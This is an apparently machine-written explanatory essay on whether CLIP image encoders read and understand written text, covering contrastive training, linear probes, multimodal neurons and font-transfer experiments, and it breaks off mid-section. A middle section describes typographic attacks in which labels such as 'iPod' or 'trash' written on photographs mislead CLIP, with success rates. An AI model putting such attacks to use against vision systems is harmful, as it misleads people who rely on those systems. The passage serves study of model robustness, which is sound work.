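# Do CLIP image encoders learn the meaning of written text, and what would that say about multimodal representation?

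## What would it mean for an image encoder to understand text?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet so that a picture and its own caption would receive similar embeddings. Developers have since used encoders of this kind in image search, image generators and language models that accept pictures.

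Many pictures from the internet contain writing, such as shop signs, book covers and bottle labels, which the image encoder receives as pixels. The encoder responds to written words even though reading is not an explicit training goal. It is harder to say what this response shows, because "reading" covers several abilities, and an encoder could have some without the others. To tell them apart, we need to know something about what the training rewards and what the usual measuring tools can show.

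### How CLIP learns

Training runs in batches. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, used batches of 32,768 pairs. The image encoder computes an embedding $x_i$ for every picture in the batch, the text encoder computes an embedding $y_j$ for every caption, and both are vectors of length 1. Their dot product $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

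$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters.

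A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities, shows the arithmetic.

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a hotel at dusk" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Photograph of the hotel | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Photograph of the soup | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the dog photograph's similarities become 3, 1 and 0, and their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. The right caption therefore gets 20.1 out of 23.8, or 84%. The right captions for the hotel and soup photographs get 58% and 71%. Down the columns, the probability of the right photograph is 84% for the dog and soup captions but only 42% for the hotel caption, which fits the soup photograph exactly as well as it fits the hotel. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, which is 0.38. Equal probabilities would give 1.10. Training then changes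 the weights of both networks slightly to raise the numbers on the diagonal and lower the others. It pushes down hardest on the similarity between the soup photograph and the hotel caption.

So the training rewards whatever in a picture helps to single out its caption from the others in the batch. It rewards nothing else.

Some of the experiments use SigLIP, a later variant of CLIP. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced SigLIP, replaces the choice among captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every possible pairing of image and caption in the batch. The training signal still comes from the captions.

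### Classification without training examples

CLIP lets a user choose the categories for classifying an image, whereas an older kind of classifier comes with a fixed list. The user writes each category as a short caption, such as "A photo of a dog.", computes the captions' embeddings, and picks the caption most similar to the picture. The top row of the table is an example, with three candidates and an answer of "dog" at 84%. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the categories. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that SigLIP models typically use the same conversion of similarities into probabilities, despite their different training loss.

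CLIP's accuracy depends on the wording of the caption. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, report 63.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, when the class names were placed in well-chosen phrases, and 56.7% when they were used alone. Accuracy probably drops because a lone noun is an unusual input for the text encoder, which was trained mostly on full-sentence captions describing the picture.

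For the study of reading, zero-shot classification supplies a cheap experiment. Write a word on an object and see whether the predicted category moves.

### What happens inside the image encoder

Most of the image encoders discussed here are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the number of tokens as $HW/P^2$ for a picture of $H \times W$ pixels cut into patches of $P \times P$ pixels. CLIP's ViT-B/32 cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 32 by 32, which makes 49 tokens. The larger ViT-L/14 uses patches of 14 by 14, which makes 256 tokens.

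The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-B/32 and 24 in ViT-L/14. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. A word 100 pixels wide crosses at least four columns of 32-pixel patches, so the encoder can identify it only by using the heads to combine information from several patches.

One extra token, the class token, does not correspond to any patch. It starts out the same for every image and collects information as it passes through the layers. Its final state summarizes the image, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) adopted from text transformers. In CLIP, a last linear map, the projection, converts that state into the embedding that is compared with caption embeddings. This embedding has 512 numbers in ViT-B/32 and 768 in ViT-L/14.

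Experiments differ in which vector they take from the image encoder. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) uses the class token before the projection for a CLIP model and the average of the patch tokens for a SigLIP model. A result about one of these vectors may not hold for the vector that CLIP compares with captions.

### Four abilities under one name

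The most basic thing an image encoder can do with writing is detect that it is there. Adding a word to a photograph also adds colour, contrast and edges, so a test for this needs a control. Gjølbye and colleagues made one for every word image by scrambling the lettering into a textured patch of the same colour, in the same position and on the same background. If the encoder's vectors for the two versions differ, they contain some information about the lettering. If the difference is the same for every word, that information is only that text is present. Before comparing words, Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the average difference over the whole vocabulary, which leaves only what varies from word to word.

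Encoding spelling means representing which letters a string has and in what order. Nonsense strings are a good test of this because they have no meaning that an encoder could use instead. Materzyńska and colleagues drew random strings of three to eight letters on a white background and checked whether the image encoder's embedding of each drawing matched the text encoder's embedding of the same string, out of 20,000 candidates. The text encoder receives character data with no font information, so a correct match has to depend on something more abstract than the shapes of the letters.

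A test of word meaning, by contrast, has to make spelling useless or, better, misleading. Gjølbye and colleagues assembled 150 triplets like *torch*, *flashlight* and *touch*. An encoder that organises words by spelling will put *torch* close to *touch*, which differs by one letter, while one that organises them by meaning should put it close to *flashlight*. They count a success when the synonym is among the ten nearest of 1,560 candidates, which would happen by chance about once in 156 attempts. Pairs of countries and capitals, such as *germany* and *berlin*, also test for meaning, because their letters have little in common. A pair like *road* and *roads* can't show which the encoder uses, because the two words are close in both spelling and meaning.

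These tests concern how words relate to other words. Words also refer to things, and Materzyńska and colleagues test whether an encoder places a picture of the written word "playground" near photographs of playgrounds. An encoder might connect a thing's written name with its photograph merely because the two often appear together, for instance on packaging, and still fail to place the word near its synonyms.

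Sentence meaning is the most demanding of the four abilities and the easiest to attribute to an encoder by mistake. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events, so an encoder that understands sentence meaning must separate them and place each near its own paraphrases. Classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, a common test, requires much less, because words like "dull" and "delightful" are enough to classify many reviews. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a test of this type on sentences rendered as images, in which CLIP did about as well as a baseline that treats each sentence as an unordered bag of words. This result is good evidence that the encoder captures information about individual words, but it leaves open whether the encoder captures any meaning beyond the word level.

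### Why sentence meaning is a surprising thing to learn

In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues give the example of a large building with a sign that reads "Caesar's". The building is a hotel, and a caption will most likely say so. If an encoder interpreted the sign literally and represented the picture as closer to Roman history, the picture would be harder to match with the right caption, and training would correct this. Because captions typically describe the object in a picture and not the writing on it, Vennam and colleagues conclude that the task gives the encoder no a priori incentive to connect writing with its meaning.

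That conclusion is a little too strong for single words. Some captions repeat text from the image, and for those pairs it helps if the image embedding contains some information about the written word. The image encoder is trained to match the text encoder's embedding of the caption, so if the text encoder puts *petrol* near *gasoline*, an image encoder that learns to match it will also put images of the two words near each other. The image encoder could learn word meanings this way even if training didn't reward it for understanding what a sign says.

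The order of words in a written sentence would matter in training only if a batch contained captions with the same words in different arrangements, and a random draw of 32,768 captions will seldom contain such a pair. Knowing roughly which words are present is usually enough to find the right caption. If the image encoder did represent what a written sentence states, beyond the words in it, the loss function would not readily explain why.

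### What a probe can show

To find out what an embedding contains, researchers most often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that receives the embedding while the encoder itself stays frozen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes it as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the vector under study, $W$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Given embeddings of rendered reviews with their labels, a probe that predicts the label for new reviews shows that some information about sentiment is there. Vennam and colleagues use this method to ask whether the information survives a change of font.

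A probe's high score needs a baseline for comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. The probe may also memorise its training data. To correct for this, Belinkov explains, Hewitt and Liang train a second probe on randomised labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract its score from the first probe's. Linear probes do better on this measure than more complicated ones. The method suits properties of single words, but Belinkov finds it less clear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences, where a study of reading would need it most.

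Low probe scores can also mislead, because a network may represent information in different terms from the ones the probe tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99% when they tested whether the piece belonged to the player or the opponent.

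The use of linear methods is motivated by the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in embedding space. In the best-known example, from word embeddings trained on text, the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". Several directions together span a subspace. Materzyńska and colleagues, for example, found that a 64-dimensional subspace of CLIP's 512-dimensional embedding space worked best for matching pictures of strings to the strings themselves.

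In its strong form, where every concept is a direction, the hypothesis is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, among them language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form says only that some concepts are directions, and hardly any finding could refute it. Their proposal is to make the claim specific. For one model, one location in it, one feature $f$ and one distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, the feature is linearly represented if there are $W$ and $b$ such that

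$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, a linear probe predicts the true value $y_f(x)$ with an average error $\ell_f$ below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ fixed beforehand. Specifying the inputs matters in practice. For example, one set of word embeddings scored 75% on an early test of analogies like the king and queen one, but under 30% on a larger test.

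*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that classes can be separable without any consistent direction between them, so a successful probe establishes less than a consistent direction would. For example, a probe might distinguish all capitals from all countries even if the step from *germany* to *berlin* points in a quite different direction from the step from *france* to *paris*.

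Finding a property with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's internal vectors. Removing a property that was easy to probe for didn't always hurt the model's performance much. But in other work, a correction guided by a probe improved a model's handling of singular and plural verbs. The only way to find out whether a model uses a property is to intervene on that property and check whether the output changes.

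A CLIP image embedding could contain information about spelling that has no effect on how CLIP ranks captions. The ranking depends on dot products between the image embedding and the caption embeddings. Suppose the image encoder stores spelling along a direction in which all the candidate captions have the same component. A change of spelling then adds the same amount to the picture's score with every caption, and rescaling the embedding to length 1 multiplies all the scores by a common factor. Neither changes the ranking, even if a probe could recover every letter of a sign in the picture from the embedding.

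## How did researchers find out that CLIP reads?

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, with first noticing that the model was learning to read. The developers saw this ability early in the project, and it improved as they continued. Earlier image classifiers also had features that responded to the presence of text, but these were too coarse to tell words apart. Developers who needed a vision system to read usually added a separate text-recognition program.

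### Five tests

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports results on five datasets that involve text. MNIST, SVHN and IIIT5K test whether a model can recognise characters or words. Hateful Memes requires it to use text to detect hateful content, and Rendered SST2 requires it to use text to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

| Dataset | What the image contains | CLIP, zero-shot | Linear probe on CLIP | Best linear probe on 56 other models | Best published result |
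|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A handwritten digit | 88.4 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| SVHN | A number in a street photograph | 51.0 | – | – | 96.4 |
| IIIT5K | A word cropped from a photograph | 90.0 | – | – | 98.9 |
| Hateful Memes | A picture with text on it | 63.3 | 77.3 | 58.6 | 78.0 |
| Rendered SST2 | A sentence from a film review | 67.9 | 80.5 | 59.0 | 97.5 |

The numbers are percentages of correct answers, except for Hateful Memes, where they measure how well a model ranks hateful examples above harmless ones (guessing would score 50). The best published systems for the last two datasets receive the text as characters, while CLIP receives only the pixels.

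The zero-shot tests are multiple choice, so CLIP's 90% on IIIT5K means that it usually picked the right word from a list. Transcribing a word without a list would be harder. The developers also found that putting quotation marks around the candidate word or number in the caption improved the results.

CLIP does much worse on street numbers, apparently because the images are blurry and low-resolution and contain repeated characters. We would expect an encoder that registers which digits are present better than how many there are to have trouble with repeated characters, but the blur makes it hard to be sure that this explains CLIP's errors.

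Oddly, zero-shot CLIP does worse on MNIST than a logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, which gets 92.5%. When the developers searched the training data for pictures resembling MNIST digits, they found almost none. But a linear probe on the image encoder's vectors gets 99.2%, so they separate the ten digits almost perfectly. The zero-shot errors must therefore come mostly from matching the digits to their captions.

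### Film reviews drawn as pictures

The developers built Rendered SST2 by turning sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, into individual images. PyTorch's *RenderedSST2* lists 6,920 images for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. Of the test images, 909 are favourable and 912 are unfavourable, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right about 50% of the time.

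One of the published examples praises a director for the energy he puts into his "nicely nuanced narrative". Another complains that the filmmakers "lack the skills" to take the story anywhere. A program could classify the first correctly from "nicely" and "nuanced" alone. The second is a little harder, because "skills" is usually a compliment and "lack" reverses it, but "lack" by itself is a good clue.

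The probe was a logistic regression that the developers trained to predict the sentiment from the image encoder's vectors just before the final projection. They used the validation images to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, then retrained on the training and validation images together. The probe classified 80.5% of the test images correctly.

CLIP matched a baseline that scored 80% using GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from 840 billion tokens of text. The baseline is a bag-of-words model, so it gives "not dull but clever" and "not clever but dull" the same representation. The half-point difference between CLIP and this baseline is about nine sentences out of 1,821, too few to matter.

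CLIP may keep some information about word order even though it tied with the baseline. The baseline is given every word, while CLIP has to recognise the words from pixels and probably misreads some of them. Information about word order could make up for those errors and produce the same score. Drawing the same sentences with their words shuffled would help to test this. The result also comes from one way of drawing the sentences, and only later studies tested whether a sentiment probe still works when the font changes.

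The test does show that CLIP's vectors contain far more usable information about the reviews than those of earlier vision models. The best probe on any of the other 56 models got 59%. Even zero-shot CLIP, which had no labelled reviews to learn from, got 67.9%. Training on captions is an obvious explanation for the gap, but CLIP also trained on different pictures, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

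### Units that respond to a photograph, a drawing and a name

Goh and colleagues examined the image encoder to find which parts respond to the text. They worked mainly with RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model. Its image encoder is a ResNet, an older kind of network that passes small filters over the picture instead of dividing it into tokens. They studied single units, or neurons, in the encoder's last convolutional layer. Each unit produces a number, its activation, which rises when the picture contains what the unit detects.

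The researchers' simplest method was to collect dataset examples, the pictures that activate a unit most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which ones activated each unit. A third method, feature visualisation, adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

Feature visualisation has trouble with a unit that responds to several kinds of picture, because it either mixes them into nonsense or shows only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that steers the image towards a theme, such as faces or text. They train a linear probe on an early layer to distinguish pictures of that theme from ordinary ones, and then look for the image $x$ that maximises

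$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\left(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the early layer's activations, $f(g(x))$ is the unit's activation, and $w$ holds the probe's weights. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each early activation would raise the unit's activation, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term therefore grows with early activations that both belong to the theme and raise the unit's activation. With a text theme, the method draws the lettering that a unit responds to, and with a face theme it draws the face.

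Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the best-known unit by looking through the dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". The paper compares it with a human neuron, described in *Nature* in 2005, that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a person-detecting unit in Inception v1, an earlier image classifier, responds to photographed faces but barely to drawn faces or text.

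Goh and colleagues measured selectivity most carefully for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. They divided its range of activations into equal intervals, sampled pictures from each, and had a person sort about 650 of them into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the pictures that activated the unit by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Activations that high would almost never occur under a normal distribution, but this unit's distribution has much thicker tails. The unit also responds, less strongly, to associates such as Mike Pence.

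This measurement estimates how often a very strong response means the image is related to Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces such a response. It also pools everything related to him, so it doesn't measure how selective the unit is for his written name.

Another unit, which Goh and colleagues call the mental illness neuron, responds to words including "depression", "anxiety", "therapy" and "psycho". It responds more weakly to sad or stressed faces and to pictures of drugs. The unit seems to represent a topic rather than a single concept, and Goh and colleagues describe CLIP's units in general as something like a visual version of the topic features found in word embeddings.

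The strongest examples can also mislead researchers about what a unit usually does. A unit for East Africa responds most strongly to flags and country names, but its moderate activations, which are far more common, seem to depend mainly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

It is unclear how many of CLIP's units are multimodal, meaning that they respond to one subject across photographs, drawings and text. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reports Goh's view that a majority show evidence of this. The count in the paper is of interpretable units, a broader category that would include a unit that detects only watermarks. In a sample of 50 units, the team judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

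Such units can also arise without joint training on pictures and captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes them in language models that were trained on text and later given image input. The units respond to particular image features and steer the output towards related words.

### The mislabelled apple

Once it was clear that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed testing whether a false label could mislead it. In the best-known demonstration, the team attached a handwritten note with the word "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP assigned higher confidence to this wrong answer than it had to the right one without the note.

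The same thing happens with text added by software. CLIP gave a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times a 95.5% probability of being an iPod and 0.2% of being a meerkat. Its top answers for a photograph of a chihuahua without text were all dog breeds, led by chihuahua at 17.5%. When "pizza" was written over the photograph, pizza got 83.7% and chihuahua fell to 1.5%.

To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues wrote each text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful when the target category became the top answer, and excluded photographs that CLIP had already put in that category. Without added text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The table gives results for linear probes on CLIP.

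| Text written on the photograph | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates are weak evidence of what an arbitrary word would do, because the team had looked for texts that work. It found some by inspecting units and others by trying short ImageNet category names. Larger benchmarks of such attacks came later.

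The experiment is still stronger evidence than the apple that the encoder connects words with their meanings. In zero-shot classification, the word on the note can match the same word in a candidate caption, so the encoder may need only the spelling. A linear probe uses no captions and learns its categories from photographs, yet the written word "trash" moves a picture into the category it learned for bins. "Meow" moves a picture into the Siamese cat category without naming it. Some ImageNet photographs contain lettering, and the probe may have learned a few words from them, but it's unlikely that many of the Siamese cat photographs include the word "meow."

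The attacks also show that the information about text affects CLIP's answers, which a successful probe alone can't show. CLIP was also tested on a version of the Stroop test, where the task is to name the colour a word is written in when the word names a different colour. People slow down and make more mistakes on such items, and CLIP had a very high error rate.

In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Miller Noever (2021) tried many variations by hand. CLIP was over 98% confident that an apple labeled "bee" was a bee. A label reading "beetle" also produced "bee", which might reflect meaning, because both are insects, or spelling, because "beetle" begins with "bee". Misspelled labels still misled CLIP about a picture of a golf ball, but changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough to make CLIP classify the picture by the object it showed rather than by the label.

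The size of the text and the presence of other words also mattered. A small "bike" label on a photograph of a Model T lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its top answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" did. "Meat loaf" fooled CLIP when written on an empty crossword grid, but had to be much larger when it appeared among other words.

Noever and Miller Noever's summary of CLIP's behaviour, "read first, look later", is too general even for their own examples. In one, CLIP recognised a garden spider with 81% confidence despite the writing in the picture. The examples are also individual images, so they show which kinds of change can matter but not how often they do.

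### One concept or two patterns?

It is tempting to say that the Spider-Man unit represents the concept of Spider-Man, whether the concept arrives as a photograph or as a word. But there is a simpler possibility. Suppose the training data contain a photograph of a man in the costume and a comic cover with the name printed on it, and both captions mention Spider-Man. Training pulls both images towards similar caption embeddings. The encoder could achieve this by learning one detector for the mask and another for the lettering, and adding them together:

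$$a = \max(0,\; u\,p + v\,t)$$

Here $p$ and $t$ measure how strongly the costume and the lettering are present, and $u$ and $v$ are positive weights. The activation $a$ is high if either the costume or the lettering is present. Such a unit connects a written name with the thing it names, but only through a shared caption word, so the encoder doesn't have to relate the name to other words.

The mental illness unit seems harder to explain in this way, because its words have little spelling in common. Still, we can always add another pattern to the explanation. If "therapy" and "anxiety" both appear in pictures with captions about mental health, the encoder could learn each word separately and connect both to the same unit. The list also includes only words that activate the unit strongly, so it doesn't show how many related words don't.

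Some units respond to unrelated things whose names share letters. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues say these may be coincidences, but also suggest that such units may be left over from early in training, when the encoder couldn't yet distinguish the words.

The languages CLIP can read suggest that it learns meanings from examples of particular words. A unit for positive sentiment responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", even though the developers had filtered the training data for English. But Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected with its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing activated the unit for the corresponding region, much as a flag might. Perhaps more French and German than Chinese got through the filter, or perhaps a new language is easier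 to learn when the alphabet is already familiar.

The most direct evidence about how written words are related in CLIP comes from comparing their vectors. Goh and colleagues rendered words as images, took the encoder's activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Without this subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both images show black text on a white background.

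With the average removed, the nearest neighbours of "Jesus" include "Christ", "God" and "Bible", which are clearly related to it in meaning. The neighbours of "France" are more mixed. CLIP gives "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", which resembles "France" mainly in spelling, and "Pairs", which is "Paris" with two letters swapped. An older set of word vectors learned from text gives mostly other countries, such as Austria and Belgium.

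The king and queen analogy works with these vectors too, but only if the researchers first mask units that respond to spelling. One of those units detects the ending "-ing", and its response weakens as the number of letters that would have to change to produce that ending increases. Since masking such units helps, the vector for a rendered word must contain both spelling and some meaning, with the spelling strong enough to interfere with the analogy.

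## Does a rendered sentence keep its meaning when the font changes?

OpenAI's sentiment probe for rendered film reviews may only have learned what certain words look like in one typeface, in which case it would fail when the typeface changed. Vennam and colleagues tested this in a short workshop paper at NeurIPS 2024. They also compared how CLIP arranges rendered captions with how a language model arranges the same captions as text.

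Vennam and colleagues used two models, which they call OpenClip and LAION-CLIP. Their OpenClip is probably OpenAI's original CLIP, because they cite OpenAI's 2021 paper for it and contrast it with a model trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images. The name is confusing because "OpenCLIP" usually refers to an open reproduction of CLIP, which the image-embedding benchmark *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) lists separately from OpenAI's model. Vennam and colleagues don't give a checkpoint or a size for either model, so a difference between the two could come from size as easily as from training data.

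### Twelve fonts, twelve probes

Vennam and colleagues rendered sentences from SST-2 and MR, two collections of film-review text with sentiment labels, in twelve fonts. These included Times New Roman, the monospaced Source Code Pro, the handwritten Cedarville and the decorative Kenia, whose letters have gaps. For each font, they trained a linear probe on the image encoder's output, then tested it on held-out sentences in all twelve fonts.

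The results are F1 scores. For a class such as favourable reviews, F1 combines precision (the share of sentences the probe labels favourable that really are) with recall (the share of favourable sentences it labels correctly). When the two classes are equally common and the errors are evenly spread, F1 is close to accuracy, and guessing gets about 0.5. A few results fall to 0.33. A probe that gives every sentence the same label would get this score if F1 is averaged over the two classes, because its F1 is 0.67 for one class and 0 for the other. So the low scores probably come from probes that always give the same label, not from probes that swap the two labels.

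The table shows part of the results for OpenClip on MR. The last row and column are for text in a cipher, one of the controls.

| Trained on | Roboto | Times New Roman | Kenia | Just Another Hand | Grey Qo | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboto | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Times New Roman | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Kenia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
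| Just Another Hand | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Grey Qo | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Cipher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Probes transfer well between the more legible fonts. A probe trained on Times New Roman scores 0.77 on Roboto, compared with 0.78 for the probe trained on Roboto itself. When probes are tested on the font they were trained on, they score between 0.70 and 0.78 on nine of the twelve fonts, for both models and both datasets. They score between 0.61 and 0.67 on Just Another Hand and Grey Qo, two of the handwriting-like fonts.

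The weak scores on Grey Qo seem to come from the encoder's trouble with the lettering. The probe trained on Roboto scores 0.64 on Grey Qo, and a probe trained on Grey Qo itself does hardly better. If the encoder had read Grey Qo well but stored the sentiment along a different direction, the second probe should have found that direction.

Dancing Script, a cursive font, gives different results. On MR with OpenClip, the Roboto probe scores only 0.57 on Dancing Script text. Dancing Script's own probe scores 0.65, and a probe trained on Shadows into Light does better still, at 0.71. The information must be in the embeddings, but some of the probes fail to detect it. This pattern disappears on SST-2, where Dancing Script's own probe scores 0.76. Vennam and colleagues report one score per combination without error bars, so differences of a few hundredths are too small to rely on.

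### What transfer between fonts establishes

Suppose that changing the font adds the same vector to the embedding of every sentence. The embedding of sentence $t$ in font $f$ is then

$$h_t^f = m_t + c_f$$

where $m_t$ depends on the sentence and $c_f$ on the font. A linear probe for two classes decides by the sign of $w \cdot h_t^f + b$, so a new font shifts every sentence's score by the same amount, namely the change in $w \cdot c_f$. If that shift is small compared with the usual distance from the decision boundary, the probe still works. The transfer results therefore suggest that the direction CLIP uses for sentiment is nearly independent of the directions along which fonts differ.

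Vennam and colleagues describe their result more broadly, as evidence of a subspace for textual semantics that abstracts away fonts. But a two-class sentiment probe finds only one direction. A general subspace for sentence meaning would also have to represent the topic, who did what to whom, and whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

Other descriptions of the work are bolder. In the abstract on the conference website, Vennam and colleagues write that the image representations can "decisively" classify sentiment. Precog, the research group behind the study, claims "strong evidence" for the subspace in its summary, *Interpreting OCR*. An F1 of 0.78 corresponds to roughly one wrong answer in five or slightly more, which is hardly decisive. It is also no better than the bag-of-words baseline on Rendered SST2, although the datasets and measures aren't identical.

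A bigger gap in the argument is that changing the font alters the shapes of the letters but not the spelling. If an encoder represented only which letters appear and in what order, a probe on its embeddings could transfer between fonts just as well. So the transfer results are good evidence against an explanation based on letter shapes, but they do nothing to rule out one based on spelling.

### Shuffled letters and ciphers

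Vennam and colleagues designed two controls for spelling. One shuffles all the characters in a sentence, including the spaces, so "good film" might become "mo fgidlo". The other is a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. They tried shifts of 9 and 13. With a shift of 9, "good film" becomes "pxxm oruv".

The cipher is the more informative control because it removes the meaning but keeps the patterns. "Good" always becomes "pxxm", so favourable reviews still share certain strings. If a probe relied only on consistent strings, it should do about as well on ciphered reviews as on readable ones.

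Probes that Vennam and colleagues trained and tested on ciphered text do much worse than those for readable text, scoring 0.58 to 0.63. Those for shuffled text score 0.53 to 0.58, which may be slightly better than guessing because shuffling preserves sentence length and letter counts. Vennam and colleagues infer that the probes for readable text rely on meaning and not on associations between characters and labels.

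I would expect the same gap, though, from an encoder that merely recognises familiar words. *Good* must appear in many of the pictures CLIP was trained on, and "pxxm" in almost none. The encoder could have learned one detector for the written word "good" and another for "dull" without relating either of them to anything else. A linear probe could then learn from the labelled reviews that the first counts in favour of a film and the second against it:

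$$\text{score}(t) = b + \sum_{v} \beta_v\, n_v(t)$$

Here $n_v(t)$ is how strongly the encoder detects word $v$ in sentence $t$, and $\beta_v$ is the weight the probe learns for that word. All the information about sentiment is in the weights $\beta_v$, which the probe learns from the labels. Such a probe would transfer between fonts if the word detectors did, and would fail on ciphered text because the encoder has no detector for "pxxm".

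One could test this by removing every review containing, say, "delightful" or "tedious" from the probe's training data, then testing the probe on sentences whose only clues are those words. The probe should still get many of these sentences right if the encoder places "delightful" near "charming", but it should do no better than chance if the encoder has an unrelated detector for each word.

The controls have another weakness. Vennam and colleagues write that the controls don't generalise across fonts, but they rendered all the control text in Roboto. When they test a cipher probe on Times New Roman, they also switch the text from cipher to English. A probe trained to treat "pxxm" as a positive sign can't be expected to work on "good", whatever the encoder represents. They needed to test ciphered text in several fonts. If a cipher probe kept its score of about 0.6 from one font to the next,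 we would know that transfer between fonts doesn't require meaning.

In the least legible fonts, probes score barely higher on readable text than on the cipher. On SST-2, OpenClip's probe for Just Another Hand gets 0.61, and the cipher probes get 0.60.

Comparing synonyms with look-alike words, as in the *torch*, *flashlight* and *touch* triplets, avoids the gibberish problem because every string is a real word. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma) takes the same approach but tests individual words, so even a clear result would not show whether CLIP image encoders capture the meaning of sentences.

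### How to compare two models' arrangements of the same sentences

The second experiment uses no labels. It tests whether captions whose embeddings are close together in a language model also have embeddings that are close together in CLIP's image encoder when the captions are rendered as images. The two sets of embeddings can't be compared number by number, because they have different lengths and the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth in the other.

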